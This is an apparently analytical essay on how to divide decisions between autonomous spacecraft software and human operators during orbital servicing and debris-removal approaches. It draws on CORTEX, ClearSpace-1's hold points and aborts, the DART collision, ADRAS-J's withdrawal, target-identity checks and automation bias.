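Some engineers want the spacecraft to make more of these decisions. *An Autonomous, End-to-End, Convex-Based Framework* (Wijayatunga, Guinane and colleagues, 2026) presents CORTEX, software that plans and flies the last part of an approach. Universe Today quotes the lead author, Minduli Wijayatunga, as saying that such spacecraft must make go/no-go decisions "without waiting for the ground to decide". Her examples are a failed thruster and a disturbance that pushes the servicer off its planned path.

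CORTEX treats the approach as an optimisation problem. It looks for the thruster firings that use the least fuel and time while keeping the servicer outside the keep-out zone as it flies around the target, then inside a narrow corridor on the final approach. Both stages must take place in sunlight, and the thrusters' exhaust must not hit the target during the final approach. The researchers put the problem in convex form, which means that a solution no small change can improve is the best overall, so a computer can find it quickly and reliably.

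If the servicer strays well off its path, CORTEX calculates a new one for another approach. If the servicer has seriously violated the keep-out zone, CORTEX sends it back to a passively safe orbit. The researchers tested this in simulation and on laboratory hardware, with disturbed orbits, thrust errors and thrusters that failed to fire on command. They report that in every case the servicer either recovered within its safety limits or retreated before entering an unsafe region.

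These results support letting the spacecraft make decisions about its own path. The evidence for those decisions is on board, and a person watching delayed data could add little. But the modelled scenario assumes that the servicer is approaching its intended client. A "go" from CORTEX therefore means only that the servicer can fly the path safely, not that the catalogue has led it to the right satellite.

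CORTEX also lets the servicer hold its position before the fly-around and again before the final approach, so that it doesn't have to operate in the Earth's shadow. At an altitude of 600 km, the shadow can last about 35 minutes of each orbit. While the servicer waits for sunlight, a person can review the evidence with little added delay if a ground station or relay is in reach.

A second argument concerns the number of missions. Wijayatunga and colleagues expect rendezvous to become routine, and note that tracked objects in low orbit rose from about 13,700 in 2019 to more than 24,000 in 2025. Banker and colleagues call reliance on human supervision "ultimately unscalable" because of safety risks, complexity and cost. They give no figures for these, and their guidance software is still under development.

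By a rough calculation, having people steer every servicer takes far more staff than having them approve only the main steps. Suppose a company flies 100 removal missions a year, and five people are on duty around the clock to steer each servicer for seven weeks, about as long as ADRAS-J took to reach its target. Each mission would take 5,880 hours of work, and the company would need about 330 full-time staff. Suppose instead that software does the steering and people approve five steps: the target, departure, recognition, entry to the keep-out zone, and contact and capture as a single step. If each approval occupies four people for three hours, a mission would take 60 hours of work, and between three and four full-time staff could cover all 100.

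The second figure doesn't include the work of gathering evidence, such as months of telescope observations and correspondence with the owner, but that work is needed whether a person or a computer decides. Scalability is therefore a strong argument against steering by hand but a weak one against requiring a few human approvals.

### Current practice near the space station

Spacecraft operations near the International Space Station still rely heavily on people. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection*, a paper on small robots that would fly around a station to inspect it, describes cargo ships approaching through a series of hold points. A hold point is a planned place where the ship waits until stated conditions are met. There are hold points both outside and inside the station's approach zone.

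The paper gives two reasons for caution. First, operators have little experience with free-flying robots outside the station, where they have flown only a handful of restricted demonstrations. Robots such as Astrobee have worked inside it, but occasional bumps there are expected and not fatal. Second, not all of the demonstrations outside succeeded. Seeker, a small inspection craft, ended its mission unsuccessfully after critical hardware failures, which even good planning software cannot overcome.

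The researchers want to change the current checkpoints, which they call inefficient and unsuited to urgent or repeated inspections, such as when a station is leaking. They also expect future stations to be empty for long periods, with no crew to watch from the window.

The proposed system divides the work much as a fixed list of targets does. An operator marks the points from which the robot should view the station and sets a radius around each. Software joins these into a tube, removes the space the station occupies and plans a path through what is left. It corrects the robot's motion more than five times a second, too often for a person to do by radio. In one mode, the robot can also wait at a point while a person confirms that its pictures cover the right area.

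Approaches to the station are an imperfect guide to debris removal. A collision there could kill people, so its operators have good reason to supervise the flying more closely than they would near a dead rocket stage. But they already know that the station is the right object, that it still works and that its owners have agreed to the approach. A removal mission might justifiably give the spacecraft more freedom in how it flies, but people would need to pay far more attention to identifying the target, checking its condition and confirming its owners' consent.

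### Authority to withdraw and authority to proceed

The need for a fast response is a strong reason to let the spacecraft withdraw by itself, as ADRAS-J did in 2024, but a much weaker reason to let it move closer by itself. If a thruster sticks open 20 metres from the target, every second without a response makes a collision more likely. If the servicer is waiting in a safe orbit for permission to move closer, an hour without an answer usually just delays the approach by an hour.

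CORTEX combines both kinds of authority. It can withdraw to a safe orbit, and it can make a new attempt after a large deviation, which takes the servicer back towards the target. An operator could let the spacecraft retreat on its own but require a person to approve the new attempt. Small corrections within an approved corridor don't need this approval, because they keep the servicer where people have already agreed it can go.

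Speed sometimes favours proceeding, such as when a sunlit period is about to end or a target is moving away. Missing such a chance usually means losing one attempt, though a servicer with little fuel may not get another. The case for proceeding is strongest during capture, when letting go of a half-gripped object could swing it into the servicer, so finishing the grip may be safer.

Operators can handle most of these cases by approving an action in advance under set conditions. For example, an operator might allow entry between 14:00 and 15:30 if the cameras and laser agree on the range to within a metre and the target's spin is within 5% of the measured rate. Software can check all of these conditions, but it can't usefully check one such as "if this is the right satellite", because much of the evidence for that is in records on the ground.

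Withdrawing uses propellant and carries risks. If each retreat and new approach uses 2 metres per second from a reserve of 20, ten false alarms end the mission. A retreat may also blow exhaust onto the target or cross another satellite's path. It relies on the same navigation data as the approach, and bad navigation data contributed to DART's collision with a satellite. Software that can withdraw without permission should still have to tell people why it did so and get their approval before returning.

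The military version of the speed argument mixes the two kinds of authority more thoroughly. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, imagines an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to respond to an approaching spacecraft. It says a "massive light-time delay" puts the decision beyond people's reach, but a signal from that orbit takes about 0.12 seconds to reach the ground. Nearly all the delay would come from people noticing the threat, understanding it and getting approval, and a commander could shorten that by approving some responses in advance.

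The paper treats an evasive manoeuvre and "defensive countermeasures" as the same problem. But a mistaken dodge wastes fuel and perhaps interrupts the satellite's service, while a mistaken attack may start a war. There is therefore a much stronger case for letting the satellite dodge on its own than for letting it attack on its own.

One of the author's proposals would also suit civil missions. The spacecraft would keep a tamper-proof record of every decision it made while out of contact, and its commanders would audit the record once contact resumed. For a servicer, the record should include the measurements that led to each withdrawal and the approval for each move forward. An audit can't reverse a mistaken capture, so it can't replace approval, but it would help engineers decide whether the limits on the software are too strict or too loose.

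### People and software in VICTUS HAZE

In 2026 the US Space Force ran an exercise called VICTUS HAZE, in which two companies' spacecraft took turns chasing each other in low orbit. *US Space Force demonstrates responsive launch for VICTUS HAZE mission* (2026), the official account from Space Systems Command, reports that True Anomaly's Jackal spacecraft launched on 3 May and Rocket Lab's spacecraft on 19 June. Rocket Lab had 24 hours' notice and had not known the orbit in advance. The account mentions "the teams operating" both vehicles, but it was published before the approaches began and doesn't explain which decisions the software would make.

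Outsiders depend on the companies for that, and the companies hope to sell more of these spacecraft. Executives from both companies told Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026) that the Space Force set the objectives and the mission's boundaries but did not script the manoeuvres. Jackal's first task was to find Rocket Lab's spacecraft, Puma, circle it, photograph it and leave after meeting set criteria. Space Systems Command allowed 72 hours, and True Anomaly said that it finished 11 hours early, according to *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission*.

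A later task is more informative about who decided what, because Puma tried to escape. True Anomaly's *VICTUS HAZE Mission Update* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. Space Systems Command assigned the task on 14 July.
2. Jackal's crew on the ground produced a validated plan in under 30 minutes.
3. Jackal closed in with a series of engine burns over 23 minutes.
4. Puma manoeuvred away, and Jackal sent data about this to the ground.
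5. The crew made a new plan, validated it and sent it up.
6. Jackal carried out the new burns and photographed Puma.

The company's planning software, Mosaic, runs on the ground. Jackal's onboard software kept track of Puma between commands, but people checked both plans before Jackal flew them. According to OKDIARIO, the company calls this arrangement "human command, machine control".

This weakens the claim that people are too slow for close-range work. A ground crew that can follow a satellite trying to escape can also approve an approach to a rocket stage that keeps to the same orbit every day. But True Anomaly doesn't state how long the second plan took or how often Jackal was in contact, so outsiders can't put its figures into the time condition. A plan that took close to 30 minutes would not fit into one pass over a single ground station, which lasts at most 13 minutes. An operator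 without a wide network of stations or relays might not be able to do the same.

Rocket Lab's spacecraft seems to have done more by itself. It carried a camera system from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to a second-hand report by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), onboard software found the target in the pictures, calculated its position and path without measuring the distance directly, and corrected the spacecraft's motion automatically. The Space Force had still chosen the target.

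The exercise therefore matches the upper rows of the allocation table, in which people choose the target and software plans the route to it. It tested little else about oversight, because both companies had given permission by agreeing to take part and the Space Force knew that both satellites worked. The Space Review's article raises the concern that a Jackal might "independently decide to approach a hostile system", but True Anomaly has described nothing close to that.

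### What autonomy scales leave out

A regulator might hope to express all this with a single number from a published scale. One such scale is in the European standard on operating spacecraft, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, which defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The examples in the last column of the table are not from the standard.

| Level | What the spacecraft can do | Example for a servicer |
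|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follow commands from the ground, with limited ability to protect itself | An operator commands each burn |
| E2 | Carry out a schedule that people planned and loaded in advance | The servicer makes three burns at set times |
| E3 | Adapt its operations to events | The servicer waits at a hold point until the range measurements agree |
| E4 | Plan its own operations to reach a goal | The servicer calculates a new approach after a missed burn |

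The standard has separate levels for the response to failures. At level F1, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state after a failure and reports to the ground. At level F2, it also returns to normal operations by itself. The two levels roughly correspond to withdrawing and proceeding. A cautious operator could combine E4 with F1, so that the servicer plans its own path but retreats after a fault and waits for a person.

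In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed another scale, with ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, an arrangement called "human in the loop". At level 6 the computer gives the person a limited time to object and then acts, which is called "human on the loop". When a servicer is out of contact, level 6 amounts to full autonomy because nobody can object in time.

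The seven levels on Orbital Express depended on which approval points its controllers enforced. A NASA tool for crewed spacecraft gives separate ratings for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, so it can record that a spacecraft does most of the observing and little of the deciding. It is the closest of these to the allocation table, although its users still have to decide which functions to rate. For example, the tool gives no rating for "confirm that this is the right object" unless someone lists that function.

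None of these scales specifies who may choose the target. Under the European standard, "remove object 22220" and "remove the most dangerous debris you can reach" could both be goals for an E4 spacecraft, although only the second lets the software choose the target. The scales also rate the planned division of work, not whether the operator has enough contact time to carry it out.

A licence can set an autonomy level for flying the spacecraft and state in words what the level doesn't cover. For example, it might permit path planning at level E4 around object 22220 and level F1 after any failure, require a named person to approve entry into the keep-out zone, and forbid the software from selecting any other object.

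## Running the approach with hold points and automatic aborts

The engineers of ClearSpace-1, a European mission to capture a satellite and remove it from orbit, have published their plan for the approach. The plan shows where people will give permission and where the spacecraft will act by itself. The European Space Agency (ESA) funds the mission, the German company OHB System leads it, and the Swiss company ClearSpace is responsible for the capture arms and the sensors that guide them.

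The original target was VESPA, an adapter left in orbit by a European rocket. Via Satellite (2024) reported that debris too small to track had hit VESPA, and that after a review with ESA the mission switched to PROBA-1. This box-shaped satellite has a mass of 95 kg and measures about 60 by 60 by 80 cm. ESA launched it in 2001 for a two-year mission, and it still works.

PROBA-1 is an easier target than most debris. ESA owns it, so getting consent is simple, and its controllers can report its condition until they switch it off for the capture. If an attempt fails, they may be able to switch its attitude control back on and steady it for another try, according to *ClearSpace-1 In-Orbit Demonstration Mission* (Steimle, Marie and colleagues, 2025).

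Published launch dates for ClearSpace-1 differ. In 2025 the mission's engineers planned to launch by the end of 2028, and *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Maier, Cunis and Nguyen, 2026) still gave 2028 in October 2026. ESA's undated web page *ClearSpace-1* gives 2029. The most recent date from the people building the spacecraft is the second quarter of 2030, in slides dated 1 July 2026 (CS-1 Team, *ADRIOS ClearSpace-1*). The slides put the preliminary design review in early 2027, so details of the approach may still change.

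### From 30 kilometres to contact

The plan uses two boundaries around the target. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) sizes them for VESPA. The outer approach zone has a radius of 1 km, and the servicer may enter it only if it always has a reliable onboard estimate of its position relative to the target. The inner keep-out zone has a radius of 6 metres, which is the sum of the two spacecraft's largest radii, increased by 50%. The same rule gives about 5.4 metres for PROBA-1, if the servicer's dimensions in the 2026 slides include its deployed panels and arms.

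The table combines those boundaries and their entry conditions with the steps for PROBA-1 described by Steimle and colleagues, and by Woicke, Jipp and colleagues, in *ADRIOS ClearSpace-1*.

| Step | Main sensors | Boundary | Conditions for going on | Response to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, 30 km behind | Narrow-angle camera | Outside the approach zone | The ground has calculated a first relative orbit and gives a "go" | Coast on a safe path |
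| Closing to a few hundred metres | Narrow-angle camera, then a ranging device as well | Enters the approach zone | Critical systems work, fuel is sufficient, and tests of navigation and manoeuvres have succeeded; the ground gives a "go" | Coast on a safe path |
| Flying around, down to 50–100 metres | Narrow-angle camera and ranging device | Between the two boundaries | The servicer has inspected the target and tested its sensors | Coast on a safe path |
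| Hold at 150 metres | Narrow-angle camera and ranging device | Between the two boundaries | Operators have loaded the plan for the next move | Avoidance manoeuvre if the servicer gets too close |
| Stop at about 10 metres | Wide-angle camera | Just outside the keep-out zone | The target is in sunlight, the software has a reliable position and orientation for it, and the ground gives a "go" | Return to 150 metres, or an avoidance manoeuvre if the fault is critical |
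| Matching the target's rotation and final approach | Wide-angle camera, then proximity sensors | Inside the keep-out zone | The servicer checks its own systems, navigation and path | The same, until the point of no return |

At 30 km the camera shows only the target's direction. Operators on the ground use a series of pictures to calculate the first relative orbit, then send it to the servicer, whose software takes over. The operators check the software's results against separate calculations of both spacecraft's orbits. The servicer can't see the target when it has to turn towards a ground station to send data, or when the target is in the Earth's shadow, so the software has to predict the motion during those gaps.

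The hold at 150 metres is further out than the closest part of the fly-around, so the servicer backs away before its first attempt to move closer to the target. While it holds position, operators load two sequences of commands. The active sequence brings the servicer back to 150 metres, and the other, which continues towards the target, stays disabled.

The servicer then moves to about 10 metres from PROBA-1 and starts estimating the satellite's position and orientation from wide-angle pictures. A "go" from operators enables the second sequence. Otherwise, the servicer carries out the first and returns. A radio failure, an unfinished review or a power cut in the control centre would therefore cause a retreat.

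The team plans to rehearse these moves for about three weeks without capturing anything. The servicer will also have to calculate and trigger an avoidance manoeuvre with its thrusters disabled, to show that the software would have responded correctly. The team has budgeted fuel for one full rehearsal and three capture attempts.

On the real attempt, the servicer may have to follow a turning target. Its designers allow for rotation of up to three degrees a second, or one turn every two minutes. At that rate, a servicer 10 metres from the target's centre might have to circle it at about half a metre a second to stay in front of one face. The servicer then moves in until PROBA-1 is between its open arms. Proximity sensors trigger the capture, the navigation system stops steering, and the arms close around the satellite before they touch it.

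Operators can intervene until the point of no return, but Steimle and colleagues don't expect this to add any safety, because the onboard fault protection already monitors the approach. The operators' real control is the "go" decision at 10 metres.

### How a servicer can coast without hitting its target

A servicer can follow a passively safe path, which misses the target even without thrust, because two spacecraft in slightly different orbits naturally move around each other. If the servicer's orbit is a little more oval than the target's, the servicer is below the target and moving ahead for part of each orbit, then above it and falling behind. Seen from the target, the servicer traces an ellipse twice as long as it is high.

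The ellipse closes only if the speed is right. Maier and colleagues give the condition as

*speed along the track = 2 × n × height above the target*,

with the servicer moving backwards when it is above. Here *n* is how fast the target goes round the Earth, about 0.0011 radians a second for PROBA-1. A servicer 50 metres above it should therefore be falling back at about 11 centimetres a second. It then traces an ellipse 100 metres high and 200 metres long without using fuel.

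Even a small error makes the ellipse drift. An along-track speed error of one millimetre a second moves it about 17 metres each orbit, or about 260 metres a day. If the servicer only moved up, down, forwards and backwards, this drift could eventually carry it into the target.

Mission planners prevent this by tilting the servicer's orbit slightly, so the servicer also swings from side to side. They time the swing so that the servicer is furthest to one side when it is at the target's altitude, and above or below the target when it crosses the target's orbital plane. Seen from behind, the servicer appears to circle the target's line of flight. If the ellipse drifts, the path becomes a corkscrew around that line, and the servicer passes around the target.

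With the wrong timing, the servicer would cross the line itself twice in each orbit. Vasconcelos and colleagues illustrate both the right and the wrong timing. The two paths can be the same size and differ only in when the servicer swings sideways, so an operator can't judge safety from the distance to the target alone.

Passive safety also weakens over time, because air resistance slows the two spacecraft by different amounts and uncertainty about their positions grows. Borelli, Gaias and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Concept of Proximity Operations in Low Earth Orbit*, simulated a small satellite circling its target's path at about 45 metres. Software checked at intervals over two days whether the satellite would stay safe for the next 12 hours without control, using a 4-metre safety margin. The satellite failed several of the checks, even though it was well away from the target at the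 time.

For most of the SpEye mission, the software must look ahead past at least two ground contacts, so that operators can learn of a problem during the first and send a correction during the second. The required period of safety therefore depends on how long operators need to respond.

### What replaces passive safety near the target

A servicer can't touch its target from a path designed to miss it, so for the final approach it has to fly straight at the target or follow its rotation. Both take continual thrust. If its thrusters fail when it is 10 metres away and closing at five centimetres a second, it will reach the target 200 seconds later, ignoring the small effect of orbital motion.

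From that point the mission relies on active safety, which means the servicer can still avoid a collision by manoeuvring. This is a weaker guarantee because onboard systems must detect the danger, calculate a suitable manoeuvre and fire working thrusters in the time remaining.

ClearSpace-1 has two computers, one for the spacecraft and one for its rendezvous equipment, and either can carry out the abort manoeuvre if the other fails. The manoeuvre must put the servicer on a path that is passively safe for at least seven days. The servicer then turns towards the Sun, stops using its thrusters and waits. Only people can decide to resume the approach. Until capture begins, the mission must keep the probability of unintentional contact within ESA's limit of 1 in 10,000.

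Woicke and colleagues estimate that one avoidance manoeuvre and the trip back would use more than 10% of the fuel budget for manoeuvres. The 2025 design has a total of almost 300 metres per second, so that is about 30 metres per second. The servicer therefore responds to minor faults by returning to the 150-metre hold, which uses less fuel.

Vasconcelos and colleagues call a gentle retreat a Cancel and an avoidance manoeuvre an Abort. They define one corridor inside another. The servicer cancels if it leaves the inner corridor but is still in the outer one, and aborts if it leaves both. Very close to the target, a gentle retreat is no longer safe enough, so the servicer aborts as soon as it leaves the inner corridor. After the point of no return, it can neither cancel nor abort.

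The Abort was tested in simulation with the servicer inside the keep-out zone and one thruster failed. A fast simulator searched for the worst starting conditions, and a more detailed one then ran many variations of them. The servicer drifted safely away. This is useful evidence that the Abort can handle a failed thruster, but the servicer also needs a rough estimate of where the target is.

SpEye has two kinds of avoidance manoeuvre. If the predicted collision is more than one orbit away, the software plans a single burn that enlarges the loop around the target. If it needs to act immediately, it picks the best of several manoeuvres that engineers calculated in advance. Borelli and colleagues note that the fast response can't always restore the sideways separation, so it may only send the satellite drifting away.

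### DART collided while its software showed it retreating

NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, a working US satellite that had finished its main mission. DART was to fly the whole approach by itself. It could send data to the ground but not receive commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART's designers thought this arrangement suited a demonstration of autonomy.

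The trouble started with a satellite-navigation receiver whose velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. DART's software continually compared its estimated position with the measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from the receiver's figures, including the wrong velocity. The new estimate then drifted away from the measurements until the software reset again, which it did about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

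Engineers had known about the velocity error but never installed the correction. Their simulator modeled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect, so ground tests could not reveal the problem. They had also made a late, inadequately tested change that gave more weight to the software's own estimate. Investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle.

DART repeatedly fired its thrusters to correct errors that were partly imaginary. Controllers had already noticed something odd in the navigation data. When DART left its waiting orbit, 40 km behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 km below it, they saw DART was using far too much fuel. They could tell the mission would probably end early, but they had no way to stop it.

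DART's main close-range sensor could measure both the direction and the distance of MUBLCOM. To switch on the full set of measurements, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor continued to supply only direction.

This combination was particularly dangerous because good direction measurements kept DART pointed at MUBLCOM while faulty navigation data gave it the wrong distance and speed. Missing the sphere should have ended the approach, but the software continued without the measurement it needed.

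The collision-avoidance system activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact. If DART was already closing at its final speed, it was about 125 metres away and still had some room to escape. But the system got DART's position and speed from the same faulty source as the guidance system. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres a second.

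Nobody knew at the time that DART and MUBLCOM had collided. DART began its planned retirement 3 minutes and 49 seconds later because it calculated that its fuel was nearly gone, although about 30% was left. The impact pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit and made it reset, after which it worked again.

The investigators also found causes in the project's management. The inexperienced design team had rejected expert advice because it thought the advice was too risky to follow. It had also adapted launch-rocket software, which carried out a timed list of fixed commands. That works for a rocket but left DART poorly prepared for measurements its programmers had not expected.

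### The command link and the abort sensor solve different problems

A working command link would have helped with the part of DART's failure that developed slowly. Controllers saw the navigation trouble and the fuel use before the close approach, and with a link they could have ordered DART to stay where it was. Even a simple "stop and move away" command would have been enough.

A command link might not have helped in the last 83 seconds. Controllers would have needed to be in contact, notice the danger and send the command in time. If they relied on DART's own position estimate, they would have seen a spacecraft backing away safely. People can't independently check faulty navigation if they see only its processed output.

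The second requirement is therefore a separate source of measurements for the abort decision. A laser rangefinder could provide one if the abort software reads it directly, before it is blended into the main position estimate. A camera could also provide one, even if the distance and the target's size are unknown. If the target's width in the image grows by 1% a second, contact is about 100 seconds away at the present speed. When DART was 125 metres from MUBLCOM and closing at 1.5 metres a second, the satellite's apparent width would have been growing by about 1.2% a second, even though the software showed DART retreating.

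A turning target can also look wider or narrower, so the abort software would need to compare several pictures or use a second measurement.

The avoidance manoeuvre must not depend on the faulty data either. Software that correctly detects an impending collision but has the wrong position for the target could fire the thrusters in the wrong direction. DART had a good measurement of the direction to MUBLCOM, so a short burn directly away from MUBLCOM would have been a better first move. The servicer would then need a second, calculated burn, because orbital motion can bring the two spacecraft together again.

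SpEye's safety system will use an immediate position estimate from the onboard software and two that arrive after a delay, one of them from precise orbit calculations. The delayed estimates could reveal a slow error like the one that wasted DART's fuel, but they would probably arrive too late to help in an 83-second emergency.

ClearSpace-1 clearly meets the first requirement, since it needs a command to continue and retreats without one. The second is less certain. Steimle and colleagues write that the "baseline close-range navigation" will monitor safety and trigger the avoidance manoeuvre. If the servicer steers by that same navigation during the final approach, a second computer won't help, because both could act on the same wrong distance. A licensing authority should ask which measurement would reveal such an error and whether it can trigger an abort by itself.

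### ADRAS-J withdrew by itself

ADRAS-J did much better in November 2024, when it approached the old Japanese rocket stage it had been inspecting. According to Astroscale, its operator, the spacecraft started 50 metres behind the stage and approached in a straight line. It then moved to about 15 metres below the fitting that a later mission, ADRAS-J2, is supposed to grip, and held its distance while matching the stage's speed and attitude.

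ADRAS-J held that position until its collision-avoidance system detected an "unexpected relative attitude anomaly" and triggered an abort. The anomaly meant that the two spacecraft were not oriented relative to each other as they should have been. The servicer moved away safely before it reached the point where a removal mission would start capture. Astroscale was still investigating the cause when it announced the result.

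ADRAS-J had also had an attitude anomaly that June, when it broke off its circuit at 50 metres about a third of the way round. SpaceNews reported in July 2024 that Astroscale said it had found the cause of the June anomaly.

These aborts are good evidence that a servicer can recognise some faults and leave without help, but they don't show that it would have survived DART's fault. ADRAS-J's software detected that something was wrong, while DART's software had a wrong estimate of its position and used it for both steering and collision avoidance. Astroscale's account also doesn't establish whether ADRAS-J would have hit the stage if it had stayed, or whether the abort was a false alarm.

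### Checking identity before passive safety ends

An abort system can keep the servicer from hitting an object, but it can't verify that the object is the right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues require a "positive inspection of the client" before the servicer enters the keep-out zone. Their other conditions cover the servicer's equipment and navigation, with no separate identity test. For an old target with similar objects nearby, the operator should add an identity test and write down the limits before launch.

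The fly-around is the best time for people to decide whether the object is the intended target. The servicer can see it from many sides at 50 to 100 metres, and can wait on a passively safe path while they study the pictures. At the 10-metre stop, they have only the rest of the sunlit period. They should therefore make the identity decision before the servicer moves to the 150-metre hold, so that at 10 metres they only need to confirm that nothing has changed.

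PROBA-1 also allows an earlier check, because it carries a navigation receiver and can report its own position until ESA switches it off. With the hypothetical camera from an earlier section, one pixel covers about five metres at a distance of 30 km. If PROBA-1's reported position is accurate to within 20 metres, its point of light should appear within a few pixels of the spot calculated from that position, after allowing for errors in the servicer's own position and pointing.

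The next table suggests when to stop the approach and who may clear each mismatch. The percentages are starting points that a mission would adjust after testing its sensors.

| Evidence | Expected for PROBA-1 | Stop the approach if | Who may clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at 30 km | The point of light is where PROBA-1 reports itself to be | It lies outside the combined error, or a second object fits as well | The servicer's navigation engineers and PROBA-1's controllers, together |
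| Size at about 100 metres | About 60 × 60 × 80 cm, not counting the launch ring | Any side differs by more than 10% | Imaging engineers, but only if they find a measurement fault and a new measurement agrees |
| Shape | A box with solar panels on five sides and no large parts sticking out | There is an extra part, or a visible side lacks something it should have | PROBA-1's engineers, with a written explanation |
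| Spin | Agrees with a recent light curve and the last data from the satellite | The rate or axis differs by more than the measurement error | Attitude analysts, after new measurements from the ground and from the servicer |
| Radio activity | Silent after ESA switches it off | A signal appears to come from the object | PROBA-1's controllers, after they have explained the signal, and the licensing authority |

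The size limit is based on what the camera can measure. At 100 metres, a side 60 cm wide covers about 34 pixels. An error of one pixel at each edge changes the measured width by about 6%, and an error in the distance adds a little more. A satellite 70 cm wide would cover about 40 pixels and fail the test. At 1 km, both satellites would be three or four pixels wide, so the test could not reliably tell them apart.

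An extra part is usually more serious than a missing one, because a debris strike can break off an antenna or tear away insulation but can't add a second solar panel. Torn insulation can stick out and look like an extra part, so PROBA-1's engineers should still see the original pictures before they decide.

Spin needs the most judgement, because it can change after the satellite loses attitude control. A mismatch might mean that the light curve is out of date, that software has misread a symmetrical shape, or that the object is a different satellite. New measurements may settle which explanation is right. If the object is turning faster than three degrees a second, the servicer must not attempt capture, even if everyone agrees that it is PROBA-1.

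A radio signal can have an innocent explanation too. The ground antenna may have picked up another satellite, or PROBA-1 may have restarted in sunlight. But a restarted PROBA-1 is no longer in the condition that people approved, and if the signal comes from a different satellite at the same position, the servicer may be about to capture the wrong one. Controllers can test whether the signal comes from another satellite by commanding PROBA-1 to stop transmitting.

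Operators could also use commands to confirm PROBA-1's identity. If ESA delayed the switch-off until the fly-around, it could order PROBA-1 to turn by a set angle at a set time while the servicer watched. A matching turn would be strong evidence that the servicer was looking at the right satellite. This test wouldn't work on a satellite that has been dead for years.

Software may stop the approach when it finds any of these mismatches, but it should not clear one. The flight director may also stop the approach but should not be able to clear a mismatch alone. For ClearSpace-1, ESA owns the target, funds the mission and approves entry into its critical phases, so PROBA-1's controllers should sign the identity decision separately from the people managing the capture. Even after a mismatch is cleared, the servicer still needs the usual "go" for its next step.

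### What to do when it is the wrong object

Suppose the pictures from 80 metres show an antenna that PROBA-1 never had, and PROBA-1's engineers can't explain it. The operator should treat the object as somebody else's satellite from then on, without waiting for proof of whose it is, and should not move the spacecraft closer for a better picture.

A servicer that has no permission to approach an object should leave. If a collision is possible, it should make its avoidance manoeuvre immediately. Otherwise a slower departure is better, because people can check the manoeuvre first. The ordinary retreat is unsuitable because it ends at a hold 150 metres from the object. Operators therefore need a third set of commands, prepared before launch, that takes the servicer out of the approach zone and keeps it moving away on a passively safe path. They should also disable every command that could bring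 it back.

If the servicer has already captured the object, releasing it immediately could leave it tumbling or cause a collision. ClearSpace-1's plan allows about a week between capture and lowering the orbit, and only ground controllers can order the descent. The operator should use this time for a final identity check. If it is the wrong object, the servicer should hold it steady while its owner and the operator agree on how to release it.

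The operator should save the original pictures and distance measurements, the servicer's position estimates and thruster firings, every command sent, and the catalogue entries and approvals behind the choice of target. It should also stop the servicer from overwriting its recordings. The servicer should move away from the object before sending its detailed data, because ClearSpace-1 has to turn towards a ground station to send that data and would lose sight of the object.

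Pictures of another country's satellite may be sensitive, so the operator should restrict access to them and ask the licensing authority before sharing them. It should not delete any records, because they may later show whether somebody was at fault, which affects liability.

The operator should notify the object's owner and the licensing authority once it concludes that this is probably the wrong object. An hour would be a reasonable deadline, even if nobody yet knows why the mistake happened. The message should give the object's position, the closest distance, the times, whether there was any contact, where the servicer is going next, and the number of someone who can answer questions at any hour. If the operator doesn't know who owns the object, or if the object may be sensitive, the licensing authority can have its government make contact.

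The satellite's owner needs to know about a close approach quickly because the satellite may already be behaving strangely. MUBLCOM was in a new orbit and had reset itself before anyone knew that DART had hit it. Once informed, the owner can check for damage, compare the satellite's data with the reported times and avoid a manoeuvre that would bring the two spacecraft together again.

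## Keeping human review effective

A person must give a "go" before ClearSpace-1 moves in from 10 metres. This check protects the mission only if the person would refuse when something is wrong. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes delays the approach without reducing the chance of a wrong target.

### How a person can approve a mistake

Suppose a servicing spacecraft's software wrongly identifies an object as its target satellite, with 97% confidence. A competent reviewer could still approve the match. The reviewer may treat it as settled and look at the pictures only to confirm it. The software may have selected those pictures and left out the one that shows an unexpected antenna. The ground station may be about to lose contact, leaving little time to check. Or the reviewer may have doubts but expect trouble from a manager for wasting a capture attempt.

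*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two errors this bias can cause. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the software didn't report it. Approving the wrong satellite because the software recommended it would be a commission error, and overlooking a second object near the servicer's path because no alarm sounded would be an omission error.

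People can have the final say and still fail to catch a machine's mistake. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts how crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The crews made the decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". People reviewing pictures from a servicing spacecraft in a safe orbit have far more time than an air-defence crew in wartime, but the extra time helps only if they use it to look for mistakes.

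### What controlled experiments found

The closest experimental evidence comes from a spacecraft simulation, but the task was to diagnose faults in the air supply, not to identify satellites. The simulation is derived from software that, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, was made for the European Space Agency to study operators in a closed cabin.

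In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults from the cabin's readings. Fourteen worked without help. The other 42 had software that named the fault, and some versions also recommended or carried out the repair. The researchers warned these students that the software was imperfect and told them to check its diagnosis before acting.

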